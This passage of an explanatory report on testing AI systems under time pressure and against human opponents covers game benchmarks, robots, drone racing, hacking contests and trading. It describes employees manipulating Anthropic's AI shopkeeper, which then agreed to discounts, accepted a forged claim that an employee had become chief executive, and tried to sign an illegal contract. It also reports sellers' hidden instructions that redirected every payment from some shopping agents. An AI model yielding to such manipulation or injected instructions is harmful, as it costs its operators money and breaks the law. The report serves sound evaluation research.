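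Time pressure affected scores less in Bird, a game where the player flaps to fly through gaps between pipes. Jev scored 6.9 with the game paused and 7.1 live. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because the model chooses a whole schedule of flaps in advance, which continues while it works on the next one. Their tasks leave out the delay of interpreting the picture on the screen, because the models receive a written description of the game instead.

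### Combining fast and slow thinking

A system can use a slow model and a fast one together, rather than choosing between speed and accuracy as in the staleness example. Wen and colleagues tested this in Real-Time Reasoning Gym, which has three games: crossing a busy road, a version of Snake, and a cooking game with a partner. They measured time in tokens instead of seconds, so the game advances one step each time the model has written a set number of tokens, whether or not it has chosen a move.

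A planning agent could reason over several steps and then carry out a sequence of moves, while a reactive agent had to answer at every step. The researchers' design, AgileThinker, ran two models in parallel. One reasoned about a frozen copy of the game for as long as it needed. The other picked a move at each step based on the current state, and could read the first model's unfinished reasoning.

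Shortening each step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000 reduced the planning agent's average score from 0.92 to 0.05 out of 1, and AgileThinker's from 0.90 to 0.58. In one game of Snake, the planning agent steered into a wall while still following a plan made for an earlier position. The reactive agent coped well with shorter steps, but when the games became harder, its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. A test that varied only the time limit would have made the reactive agent look the most robust of the three.

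Counting tokens makes the test repeatable, because a busy network or a slow computer doesn't affect the result, but it also means the test doesn't show how a system will perform on a particular computer. Wen and colleagues checked their results against a real clock, and AgileThinker again came first in all three games. But each step lasted six minutes, because the models took that long to write about 8,000 tokens. The check supports the comparison between the designs but doesn't show that any of them could play these games at close to the speed people do. AgileThinker also runs two models at once, so some of its advantage may come from using more computing in the same time.

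The slow model can instead work between games. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures, try out corrections in paused games and write instructions for Jev to follow in later ones. After two rounds, Jev's live score on new tasks rose from 13.5 to 24.2, with no help from the slow model during play. This method works only where the slow model can safely try out corrections on saved positions. Testers should check such instructions on changed versions of the task, since Pan and colleagues tested them only on the same six types of game.

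### Opponents who are also short of time

When several machines play each other, a live clock slows all of them, and a machine can gain because its rivals get worse. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a four-player shooting game. The turn-based version waits for every player to decide. The live versions advance every 250 or 40 milliseconds, and a player that hasn't decided does nothing for that step.

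Gemini-3.1 Pro was the best of the five main models in the turn-based game, but it typically took 3.2 seconds to reply, and the fastest version of the game runs about 80 steps in that time. The table shows scores out of 1. In the cooperative game, four copies of the same player collect coins while avoiding gun turrets. In the competitive game, each player tries to be the last one alive.

| Player and game | Turn-based | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
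|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro, cooperative | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro, competitive | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B, competitive | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Random moves, competitive | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Simple scripted bot, cooperative | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Gemini's score fell sharply in the cooperative game, where the turrets kept firing at full speed. It held up much better in the competitive game because most of its strong rivals were slow too. The small model Qwen-3.5 9B's score rose under time pressure, but a player that moved at random gained just as much in a separate tournament. Neither could have been making better decisions, so their gains must have come from weaker opposition.

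Results against rivals need a measure that doesn't depend on the rivals. Gemini hit its target with 82% of its shots in the turn-based game and 23% with 40-millisecond steps, while the share of turret attacks that hit Gemini rose from 31% to 89%. The scripted bot decided almost instantly and performed about the same at every game speed. At the fastest speed, it did far better than any language model in the cooperative game.

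Additions that improve decisions can also stop helping if they take too long. One version of Gemini controlled all four players together, which helped them coordinate but raised its typical reply time from 3.2 to 4.9 seconds. It did better than separate control in the turn-based game but had little or no advantage with 40-millisecond steps. Giving Gemini a memory and several rounds of reasoning raised the reply time to 5.9 seconds. This also helped in the turn-based game, but at the fastest speed it did worse than asking the model directly. A company that tests such additions with the environment paused may adopt ones that make the live system worse.

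What happens while a model is deciding can matter as much as how long it takes. In RealtimeBench the last command continues, so Mario keeps running, whereas in ROAR the player stands still. *OmniGameArena* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared games that paused while each model thought with games that kept running. In a game about shooting monsters, all four models did worse without the pause, and GPT-5.5's score fell by 0.41, to about 0.06. In a game where parts of the floor drop away, two of the four did better without it. The best tactic there is to stand on a safe tile and move only when it is about to fall, so acting less often can help. Each score comes from only five games, so these improvements may also be partly luck.

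Lin and colleagues counted only the models' computing time and left out network delays, because these don't reflect a model's ability. This is sensible for comparing models, but a company that plans to use one over the internet should include network delays, since a late answer does the same harm whatever delayed it.

### Separating lost time from lost quality

Subtracting a machine's live score from its paused score gives the total loss from time pressure, but not its cause. A late move can put the machine in an unfamiliar position, where its next decision is worse as well as late. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, found a way to measure the loss from late decisions separately from the loss from worse ones.

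They used a scene from the game Doom in which the player stands in the middle of a room and shoots approaching enemies. A script with access to the enemies' exact positions served as the teacher. The researchers trained a small neural network, the decider, to imitate it. They then ran three players on a live clock:

1. the teacher, acting with no added delay
2. the same teacher, which before each action sent a request to the decider, waited for the answer and threw it away
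3. the decider itself

The first two players use the same rules, so any difference between them comes from waiting. The second and third wait about equally long, so any difference between them comes from the decisions. If A is the share of shots that hit,

total loss = (A₁ − A₂) + (A₂ − A₃)

where the first bracket is the loss from time and the second is the loss from quality. In the first study, the three players hit with 95.5%, 86.8% and 80.0% of their shots. The decider therefore lost 8.7 percentage points to time and 6.8 to quality.

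| Test | Points lost to time | Points lost to quality |
|---|---|---|
| Windows computer, 18 games | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| Windows computer, 56 games | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Linux computer, 56 games | −0.1 | 5.6 |
| Linux computer with delays copied from Windows, 100 games | 9.8 | 5.8 |

The loss from time disappeared when the researchers moved the same decider to a Linux computer. The decider typically needed about 2 milliseconds, and the game advanced every 28.6 milliseconds, so it should nearly always have been on time. But on the Windows computer, irregular delays made it miss 7 to 8% of the game's steps, compared with less than 0.1% on the Linux computer. When the researchers imposed the Windows delays on the Linux computer, the loss from time returned. The loss from quality stayed between about 5.6 and 6.8 points in all four tests, so it seems to come from the decider itself, at least in this scene.

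A team that had tested only on the Windows computer might have spent months building a faster network when the problem was the computer. To reduce the network's remaining mistakes, the researchers retrained it on situations from its own play, labelled with the teacher's choices. It gained 2.6 points on the Windows computer and 3.1 on the Linux one.

A common shortcut is to measure how long a machine takes, round the delay to whole steps of the game, and simulate the result without a live clock. This would have missed the problem, because most of the decider's answers took less than one step. The method predicted that the decider would hit with 98.6% of its shots, but in live play on the same games it hit with 83.8%.

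The method requires a good teacher and similar delays for the second and third players. In the first study, the shares of missed steps differed by more than the researchers' limit in two of the five pairs of runs. In another Doom scene, the teacher ran down a corridor without shooting, and on the Linux computer the decider outscored it by 4.6 points. This made the "loss from quality" negative, which reflected the teacher's poor play more than the decider's quality. Many real tasks have no scripted expert that can stand in for the machine, so the tester may have to use the three runs from the staleness example instead.

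### Hard deadlines

A slightly late decision is slightly worse in the Doom scene but may be useless on a production line, and robots can face hard deadlines of a few milliseconds. Shin and colleagues simulated a conveyor belt on which each part reaches a sorting gate 400 milliseconds after a camera sees it. If no decision has arrived by then, the part passes.

One experiment added delays of different lengths to a perfect teacher and a trained decider. The teacher's costs from errors stayed at 0.03 units a part with delays of up to 380 milliseconds. With no added delay, the decider's costs were 0.84 units a part higher than the teacher's, and it let through 11.2% of the defective parts. With delays of 400 milliseconds or more, every decision was late, every part passed, and costs were 7.52 units a part for both. A better decider would not have reduced costs at these delays, and a faster one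 would have made almost no difference at 100 milliseconds.

Near a deadline, the average delay doesn't show how often answers will be late. When the teacher's delay varied by up to 50 milliseconds either side of 360, it was late for 30.4% of parts even though its average was within the limit. The test itself can also cause delays. When four simulations ran at once on the same computer, with added delays of 340 to 370 milliseconds, the decider was late for 6 to 13% of parts. When the simulations ran one at a time, it was late for less than 0.5%. A tester should report the share of late answers as well as the average delay, and run the test on the computer the machine will use, with its normal workload.

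### Hacking competitions

With a deadline of hours or days, a few seconds of delay hardly matter, so testers want to know whether a machine keeps making progress when it has more time. Hacking competitions provide some evidence because people and AI agents can work on the same problems for the same period. In the most common format, capture the flag, entrants solve security puzzles, and each solution reveals hidden text that proves they succeeded.

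In March 2025, the contest company Hack The Box and the research group Palisade held a 48-hour contest for AI agents and people. About 400 teams entered. Palisade reported that the best AI team finished in the top 5% and that several AI teams solved 19 of the 20 puzzles. In another contest with about 8,000 teams, the best AI team finished in the top 10%. Palisade estimated from these results that the agents could reliably solve puzzles that took a typical participant up to an hour.

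Progress in a long contest can change sharply after the first hour. Anthropic's model Claude solved 13 of 30 puzzles in the first hour of another 2025 contest, but only two more in the next two days. Its first-hour result would have suggested that it was about to finish the set. People often start more slowly and keep going, so the ranking can depend on when the contest ends. Testers should plot each entrant's solved puzzles over time, because the final total doesn't show when they were solved.

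These results are from 2025, and the models available in late 2026 are much stronger. The developers of an agent called CAI reported that it captured 41 of 45 flags at NeuroGrid, a later Hack The Box contest. When the best entrants nearly complete a contest, their scores no longer measure how much better one is than another.

### Who counts as a human or an AI entrant

An autonomous agent works without help once the contest starts, while an AI-assisted team has people who choose which puzzles to attempt, notice when the model is stuck and correct its mistakes. A good result for such a team therefore does not show what the model could do alone, and a poor result for an agent does not show how much it would help an expert. Developers may restart or repair an "autonomous" agent during the contest, so organisers should record every such intervention. They should also ask whether the human teams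 used AI, since otherwise the comparison may be between two kinds of AI use.

Puzzles also stay the same while entrants work on them. In attack-and-defence contests, each team protects its own computers while attacking the others, so its opponents can respond. DARPA, a US defence research agency, held such a contest for seven autonomous systems in 2016. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last. That result is old, but an agent that solves 41 fixed puzzles still hasn't shown that it can cope with a defender who notices the attack and changes the system.

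Comparisons with people also depend on who enters. An AI team that comes 20th out of 400 is in the top 5%, but if 250 of those teams solved nothing, it is in the top 13% of the 150 that solved anything. The human entrants may be students trying a contest for the first time, and the best professionals may not have entered. AI entrants are also self-selected, because developers are more likely to enter, and to announce results, when they expect to do well.

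Reporting only the best AI team adds to the problem. Even if seven AI teams were no better than seven teams drawn at random from the human entrants, the best of them would finish in about the top 13% on average. It is fairer to compare the best AI team with the best human team, and the median AI team with the median human team.

Effort is harder to compare. A human team may submit a solution ten hours after opening a puzzle but have worked on it for only two, spending the rest asleep or on other puzzles. Counting all ten hours would make the puzzle look five times as hard as it was and overstate the achievement of any machine that solved it. An AI team can run many copies of its agent. If one attempt has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of solving it at least once. Both sides can meet the same 48-hour deadline with very different amounts of work,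 so organisers should report the hours people worked, the number of attempts by each agent and the cost of its computing.

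## Racing and playing against humans in the physical world

Entrants in a hacking competition can think about a puzzle for hours, but a table tennis robot often has less than half a second between shots to see the ball, choose a stroke and swing its arm. Physical contests like this test speed severely, but whether they also test robustness depends on how much the human can interfere with the machine. A table tennis player chooses every shot the robot has to return, while a drone pilot mostly flies the same course as the machine.

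### How Ace plays table tennis

*Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (2026) describes Ace, which Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues built at Sony's AI division. Ace holds its racket on an arm with six rotating joints and a base that slides in two directions. Nine cameras around the court locate the ball 200 times a second, to within about 3 millimetres and with a delay of about 10 milliseconds. Three more units follow the ball with moving mirrors and measure its spin at least 400 times a second by watching the logo printed on it turn.

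Every 32 milliseconds, a neural network chooses a target position and speed for each joint. Other software then plots a smooth path to that target and an escape path that would bring the arm safely to rest. If the arm would hit the table or itself, it takes the previous escape path instead.

Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) puts the total delay of Ace, a table tennis robot, at 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. A ball moving at 20 metres a second travels 40 centimetres during Ace's delay and 4.6 metres, more than the length of the table, during a player's. People therefore have to start moving early, partly by reading the opponent's body and racket, while Ace can wait for the ball. Its rally network receives information about the ball, the robot's arm and the kind of shot wanted, but not the opponent, so a feint with the shoulders can't fool it. Ace also has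 little trouble with balls that clip the net. In one rally, its arm changed course 49 milliseconds after the ball touched the net.

In the training that Dürr and colleagues describe, the network practised single shots in simulation, with no simulated opponent looking for ways to beat it. Each attempt began with an incoming ball and ended once the robot had hit or missed it. The researchers had no good model of how people play, so they rewarded the network for good returns instead of for winning points. This is not self-play in this report's sense, although Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, has said that the robot improves by playing against itself.

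### The matches of April 2025

Ace played five elite players, each with more than ten years of intensive training, and two professionals from Japan's T.League. Two licensed umpires enforced the international rules, with a few differences. The first side to reach 11 points won the game, even without a two-point lead. Ace also served with one arm, tossing the ball from a small cup, which the rules allow only for players whose disability prevents a normal toss. Five of the 20 games ended 11–10 and would have continued under the usual rules. Ace won two of those five, so the scoring change doesn't seem to have helped it.

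| Opponents | Matches Ace won | Games Ace won | Points won directly on serve, Ace and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five elite players | 3 of 5 | 7 of 13 | 16 and 8 |
| Two professionals | 0 of 2 | 1 of 7 | 4 and 7 |

The humans won most of their points with fast topspin shots. Ace returned balls travelling at up to 14 metres a second about as reliably as the humans did, or more so, but its return rate dropped noticeably above 16. The humans' winning shots were faster and had more spin than their ordinary ones, while Ace's were much like the rest of its shots. Ace therefore seems to have won by keeping the ball in play until the human missed.

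Unlike the cyclic attack on KataGo, hitting the ball harder also works against people, whose return rate fell at similar speeds. The professionals probably won because they were better players.

Less than a year earlier, Google DeepMind's robot had played at a much lower level. D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) report in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* that it won 13 of 29 matches against people it had never faced, from beginners to tournament players. They rated it a solid amateur. The robot used a factory-made arm on two tracks and did not serve, so its win rate can't be compared directly with Ace's.

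### Whether players could learn Ace's weaknesses

All seven of Ace's opponents in April 2025 were playing it for the first time, after two minutes of practice. During practice, Ace returned every ball to the same place with moderate topspin, so the players saw almost nothing of how it would play in a match. The researchers also hadn't used any data on these players to prepare Ace. The matches were therefore reasonably fair, but the players had very little chance to find a weakness in Ace's play.

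Ace is also hard for opponents to read. Mayuka Taira, a professional who lost to Ace in December 2025, said she couldn't sense which shots it disliked because it showed no reactions (Onmanorama, 2026). Opponents could partly make up for this by studying recordings. Dürr and colleagues have published full games and the share of shots that Ace returned at each speed and spin. Ace used only 15 types of serve against the elite players, so someone who had studied them would probably lose fewer points when Ace serves.

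Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has both beaten and lost to Ace, may already have found a useful tactic against it. Takenaka told Sony that when a serve had complex spin, Ace's return did too, but a "knuckle" serve, which has little spin, drew a simpler return that was easier to attack. Onmanorama reports that Takenaka thought this was the main reason for winning. This is one player's impression, but it would be easy to test. Several players could mix knuckle and spinning serves at random, and a tester could compare how many points they won with each.

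Ace's builders expect opponents to find more weaknesses. Nation Thailand reports that Dürr considers professionals especially good at adjusting to an opponent and exposing weaknesses, and that Sony is still working on this. His team learned that its simulator made very fast balls drop too early when stronger opponents hit smashes against Ace. Sony AI also reports that Ace tends to hit the ball soon after the bounce even when moving back would be better, which may limit its range of shots.

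### Ace against professionals in 2026

Sony then gave Ace a larger network, more powerful motors and better physics models. It also expanded the training data with shots from the April 2025 matches and from later sessions with professionals. Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026) reports Sony's statement that Ace beat three of four highly skilled players in December 2025. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists Ace's best-of-three matches against eight professionals between February and April 2026.

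| Player | Best world ranking | Date in 2026 | Matches Ace won | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao (women's) | 195 | 17 February | 100% | No |
| Shiomi (women's) | 32 | 26 February | 75% | No |
| Ono (men's) | 296 | 4 March | 0% | No |
| Shiomi (women's) | 32 | 18 March | 100% | No |
| Okano (men's) | 179 | 18 March | 100% | No |
| Kihara (women's) | 13 | 25 March | 100% | Yes |
| Ryuzaki (men's) | 99 | 25 March | 33% | Yes |
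| Igarashi (men's) | 211 | 25 March | 50% | Yes |
| Hirano (women's) | 5 | 21 April | 100% | Yes |

Sony concludes that Ace can consistently outperform professionals, which fairly describes its results against the women but not against the men. After losing to Ace, Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, guessed that it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. She thought men with more power or a better serve could break through its defence.

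Ono's result is the most interesting for a tester because Ace didn't win a match against him, even though his best ranking is the lowest of the eight players'. He may have had a good day, or his style may exploit the robot's weaknesses, which would be another case of non-transitivity. Inviting him back, along with other players who use the same style, would show which.

Players still had little opportunity to study Ace. Shiomi is the only player listed twice, and she did no better the second time. All the matches took place before Nature published the paper on 22 April, so these players couldn't have prepared from its figures. Ace had also trained on shots from its earlier defeats.

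### Swift and the racing pilots

In first-person drone racing, each pilot steers a drone through a series of gates while wearing a headset that shows the view from the drone's camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes races between an autonomous drone called Swift and three human champions. The races took place in June 2022 in a hangar near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates.

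Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time, 17.47 seconds, about half a second ahead of the best human time. A racer evenly matched with the pilots would win at least 15 of 25 about 21% of the time, so the lap times are better evidence of Swift's speed than the race results. Swift took 40 milliseconds to respond to what it sensed, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. It also had an inertial sensor that measured the drone's acceleration, which pilots on the ground can't feel. The pilots had a faster camera, at 120 images a second against Swift's 30.

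The pilots had a week to practise on the track, far longer than Ace's opponents. But the pilots had less to exploit, because Swift could not detect its opponent and flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind. A human pilot who is well ahead, by contrast, can slow down to avoid a crash.

Swift lost four races after colliding with the other drone, four after hitting a gate, and only two because it was slower. Kaufmann and colleagues don't suggest that anyone caused a collision on purpose, but their rules would have rewarded it. If both drones crashed and couldn't finish, the one that had gone further won. A drone that could still fly was allowed to continue, and human pilots are good at recovering from crashes, whereas Swift wasn't trained to do so. A pilot slightly ahead could therefore have gained by braking inside a gate and letting Swift hit his drone.

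Swift also benefited from racing in a controlled hall, because its vision system could fail if the lighting changed the look of the track. According to Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, Guido de Croon, a robotics researcher at Delft University of Technology, thinks such a system would also have to cope with wind, less clearly defined gates and other racing drones before it could beat people in every racing environment.

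### MonoRace in Abu Dhabi

De Croon's group won the next major contest, held in Abu Dhabi on 11 and 12 April 2025. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. The organisers supplied the drones and set the course, and teams could not use outside tracking equipment or measure the track precisely. Swift's developers, by contrast, had used a motion-capture system to collect training data on their own track.

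The drone weighed 966 grams and carried one forward-facing camera, an inertial sensor and a small computer. The camera took 90 images a second, which the drone used to work out its position, and a tiny neural network sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. At its top speed of 28 metres a second, the drone flew about 31 centimetres between images and about 6 centimetres between commands.

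Races were two laps through 11 gates, and MonoRace's fastest time was 16.56 seconds. It beat three human world champions in three knockout rounds, but none of the three recorded a finishing time against it. The official results for the final show no time for MonoRace either, so that race can't be used to compare their speeds. The two pilots it beat in the semi-final and final took between 19.7 and 24.1 seconds in their other heats.

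The team trained several networks and found that the faster ones were less reliable. The safest finished 38 of 43 flights, and a faster one called M17 finished five of seven. Both of M17's crashes happened when hard turns overloaded the inertial sensor. The team then had the drone use a model of its own motion whenever the sensor was overloaded, and M17 finished all three flights with that correction. MonoRace also completed a run in which electrical interference had corrupted half its images. These are impressive results against accidental faults such as a bent cable, but an opponent could try to corrupt the images when it would do the most damage.

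### What a race can test

A race mainly tests speed and precision because nearly all of the machine's problems come from the course. In Abu Dhabi, the network M17 won the solo time trial and then flew the quarter-final against a human in 17.18 seconds. The team named each network after its fastest time, rounded down to a whole second, so M17 had never finished in less than 17 seconds. Racing a person therefore slowed it by at most about 0.2 seconds, allowing for small differences in how the times were measured.

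Other aircraft caused more trouble in a separate race between four autonomous drones. MonoRace flew more than twice as fast as the slowest and had to overtake other drones, which it couldn't detect. It flew into one, though nobody had planned an attack, and finished third.

To measure resistance to interference, a tester could add a second drone whose pilot earns points only for making the autonomous drone lose time or crash. The rules would need to define which kinds of blocking are allowed, because a pilot can stop a racing drone by parking in a gate. Comparing these races with solo runs on the same course would show how much harm the interference did.

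### Air combat

In 2020, DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition in simulated one-on-one air combat at close range, as a low-risk step towards flying AI in real aircraft. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an entry that switched between policies trained for different parts of a fight. Its practice opponents included other finalists and expert fighter pilots. In the August final, a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

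The simulator gave Heron's program the exact position and movement of the enemy aircraft at all times, while the pilot had to keep track of his opponent through a virtual-reality headset. The program also made very accurate head-on gun attacks, which US pilots are not allowed to practise in training because of the danger of collision, a danger that is absent in a simulator. The pilot changed his tactics in the fifth fight and lasted longer, but five fights were hardly enough to learn how the program flew.

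In September 2023, an AI-controlled X-62A, a modified F-16, flew against a human-piloted F-16 over California. The aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other. The AI had to obey safety rules, and pilots aboard the X-62A could take over, though DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights. The X-62A reportedly received its opponent's position over a data link, which a real enemy would not provide. DARPA did not announce who won. Its engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, so a weakness a pilot found on one flight might no longer have existed on the next.

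In June 2025, Saab and the defence company Helsing demonstrated air combat beyond visual range by flying an AI agent in a Gripen E fighter against a crewed Gripen D. In this kind of combat, the timing of a missile shot matters more than split-second aim.

### Comparing the contests

| Contest | Time available | How the human could interfere | Chance to study the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace, 2025 | Often under half a second between shots | Choose the speed, spin and direction of every ball | Two minutes of practice, then one match |
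| Swift, 2022 | Continuous flight; 40 ms to respond, against 220 ms for pilots | Little, except by blocking or colliding | A week on the same track |
| MonoRace, 2025 | Continuous flight; a new motor command every 2 ms | Little, except by blocking or colliding | A two-day event |
| AlphaDogfight final, 2020 | Continuous flight | Manoeuvre freely and shoot | Five simulated fights |
| X-62A, 2023 | Continuous flight | Manoeuvre within safety rules | Unclear; the software kept changing |

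Ace's opponents had the most freedom to exploit a system's weaknesses in a physical contest, but only minutes to find them. Swift's opponents had a week to practise, though racing gave them few ways to use what they learned. A better test would be to keep one unchanged version of Ace in a professional training hall for a month and pay players for any tactic that kept working. Finding players might not be hard, since Sony AI quotes Hirano as saying that top players would probably want to practise against it.

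## Testing machines that trade and bargain

A weakness in a machine that sets prices is more serious than one in a table tennis robot, because an opponent can use it to take the owner's money rather than just win a match. Anyone who finds such a weakness will probably want to exploit it again before the owner notices.

### The day traders and the pricing program

From late 2007, two Norwegian day traders made money from a program that Timber Hill, an automated trading firm, ran on the Oslo stock exchange. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. All day the program offered to buy certain shares at one price, the bid, and sell them at a slightly higher price, the ask, and it was supposed to earn the difference. The traders didn't know each other, but both noticed that in some thinly traded shares the program moved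 its prices after every trade, however few shares changed hands.

The Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012) describes how traders took advantage of the way a trading program set its prices. A trader first bought a large block of shares from the program, which then raised its bid and ask prices. He then bought a few shares at a time, and each purchase raised the prices again. When the bid was high enough, he sold all the shares back, usually within a few minutes. The method also worked in reverse, starting with a large sale.

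Suppose the program offers to buy shares at 100.00 kroner and sell them at 100.50, accepts up to 2,000 shares a trade, and moves both prices by 0.25 after each trade.

| Step | Price per share | Trader's cash | Program's bid afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 shares | 100.50 | −100,500 | 100.25 |
| Buy 10 shares, seven times | 100.75, rising to 102.25 | −7,105 | 102.00 |
| Sell all 1,070 shares | 102.00 | +109,140 | 101.75 |

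The trader makes 1,535 kroner before fees, nearly all of it on the first block. If s is the gap between bid and ask, k the amount the prices move per trade and n the number of small purchases, then

profit per share in the first block = k (n + 1) − s

which is positive here from the second small purchase onwards. If the program instead moved its prices in proportion to the size of the trade, by 0.25 for every 1,000 shares, the same purchases would raise the bid only to about 100.27, and the trader would lose 267 kroner.

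Replaying old trades through the program would probably not have revealed the flaw, because recorded orders don't react to the program's new prices. A tester could have a computer search for a sequence of trades that starts and ends with no shares and makes a profit. In this example, four trades are enough. Information Age quotes Larsen, one of the real attackers, as saying that he could see how the program behaved after trading against it "a few times".

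Veiby grossed 243,000 kroner (about $42,000) in 42 episodes, and Larsen grossed 156,442 kroner (about $27,000) in 30. The dollar figures use the exchange rate from TradeWinds' report on the case. The two men sometimes lost money, because other traders could intervene and disturb the prices. The exchange's surveillance system raised several alarms, and in March 2008 the exchange briefly halted trading in one of the shares.

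### How the courts ruled

In October 2010, Oslo's district court convicted Veiby and Larsen of market manipulation. It gave Veiby a suspended sentence of 120 days and confiscated 165,000 kroner from him, and gave Larsen a suspended sentence of 90 days and confiscated 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

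All five judges agreed that the trades fitted the law's definition of manipulation, according to slides by the prosecutor in the case (Knudsen (2012), in *Robotsaken*). The majority nevertheless held that the law was not meant to punish this conduct. According to the Supreme Court of Norway's English summary, the majority gave weight to the traders' openness and to signs that the market generally accepted what they did, and saw them as reacting to an inefficiency. The two dissenting judges replied that a human dealer would soon have noticed the losses and stopped, whereas the program kept making the same mistake for months.

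The majority added that a firm may sensibly choose a program with a known flaw if a better one would cost more than the flaw does. This approach to robustness is reasonable, but it requires the firm to know how much the flaw costs and how quickly that cost could grow. A firm also should not rely on the courts to deter such trades. It should not assume that the ruling makes every similar trade legal either, since the majority said that it had doubts and Knudsen noted that new EU rules were on the way.

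### Project Vend

Timber Hill's program followed a fixed rule, and the traders only had to learn it. A language model can negotiate in ordinary conversation, which gives customers many more ways to influence it. In early 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, had a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the company's messaging system.

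Anthropic reported that the shop lost money. Customers talked Claudius into discounts, used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted, and got some items free. But many of its mistakes involved no manipulation. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and sold cola for $3 beside a fridge where staff could take it for free.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5) and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites, and collect payment before placing an order. It was instructed to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second AI agent, Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive and set sales targets.

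Weekly losses became rare, and Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes. After the chief executive was introduced, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which probably offset some of the savings on discounts. The chief executive refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. It used the same underlying model as Claudius and, according to Anthropic, shared many of its blind spots.

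| Phase | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| First | Gave discounts and free items to customers who pressed for them | Manipulation |
| First | Ignored a $100 offer for drinks that cost $15 | Poor judgement |
| First | Sold metal cubes for less than it had paid | Both |
| Second | Believed an unsupported claim about a staff vote and announced that an employee was now chief executive | Manipulation |
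| Second | Prepared to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which US law forbids | Poor judgement |
| Second | Tried to hire a guard for less than California's minimum wage | Poor judgement |

The metal cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. In its first report, Anthropic blamed Claudius for quoting prices without research, while in its second it wrote that mischievous employees had goaded Claudius into selling at a loss. Both explanations may be true, but nobody asked for the same cubes without pressuring Claudius, so it is impossible to tell how much of the loss came from manipulation. The three mistakes in the second phase did little or no financial harm because staff stepped in.

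Project Vend also can't show which change helped most, because Anthropic kept altering the system. Anthropic's employees also grew tired of asking for discounts, so some of the 80% fall may reflect less pressure from them rather than improvements to the shopkeeper.

Anthropic then let reporters in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom test both the first and second set-ups. The reporters, who had no part in building the system, found new ways to get free goods. The newspaper's account, published in December 2025, describes reporters using forged company documents to overrule the AI chief executive. This was a better test than another month in Anthropic's office, but Anthropic's report gives no figures for it, so the report doesn't show whether the second set-up lost less than the first.

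### Fast sellers and better sellers

A simulation makes it possible to give every model the same customers and sellers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a market in which AI agents shop for customers and other agents represent restaurants or building contractors. The shopping agent searches, asks questions, receives offers and pays. Its result is

utility = value × fit − price

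where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every one of the customer's requirements and 0 if it misses any. The value is twice the average price of the goods. If a meal usually costs $12, a suitable one for $11 is worth 24 − 11 = $13 to the customer, while an unsuitable one for $9 costs the customer $9.

Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time even though no deadline forced it to hurry. The lowest rate was for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors, and it still chose the third offer only 13.3% of the time. Suppose three equally good sellers charge $10, $12 and $14. A buyer that takes the first offer pays $12 on average if the sellers reply in random order, but always pays $14 if the $14 seller's software is always the fastest. Sellers then gain more from replying quickly than from lowering their prices. Accepting the first of several identical offers does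 no harm, so a tester needs to vary both the quality of the offers and the order in which they arrive.

Bansal and colleagues also had some sellers use false credentials, false claims of popularity, scare stories about competitors, or hidden instructions to the shopping agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, while hidden instructions often redirected every payment from GPT-4o and two small open models. Yet Sonnet 4.5 could still be a poor buyer, as it was one of the two models that took the first offer every time in some conditions.

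Sonnet 4.5's resistance was also tested only against text that the researchers had written in advance. The same model ran Claudius in the later part of Project Vend's second phase, when employees could see its replies and change their approach. Some of the tricks that worked may have been used on the earlier Sonnet 4.0, but one would expect a model to do better on a static test than against an adaptive attack. These are 2025 models, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

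### A competition between negotiators

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so that only the instructions differed. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer.

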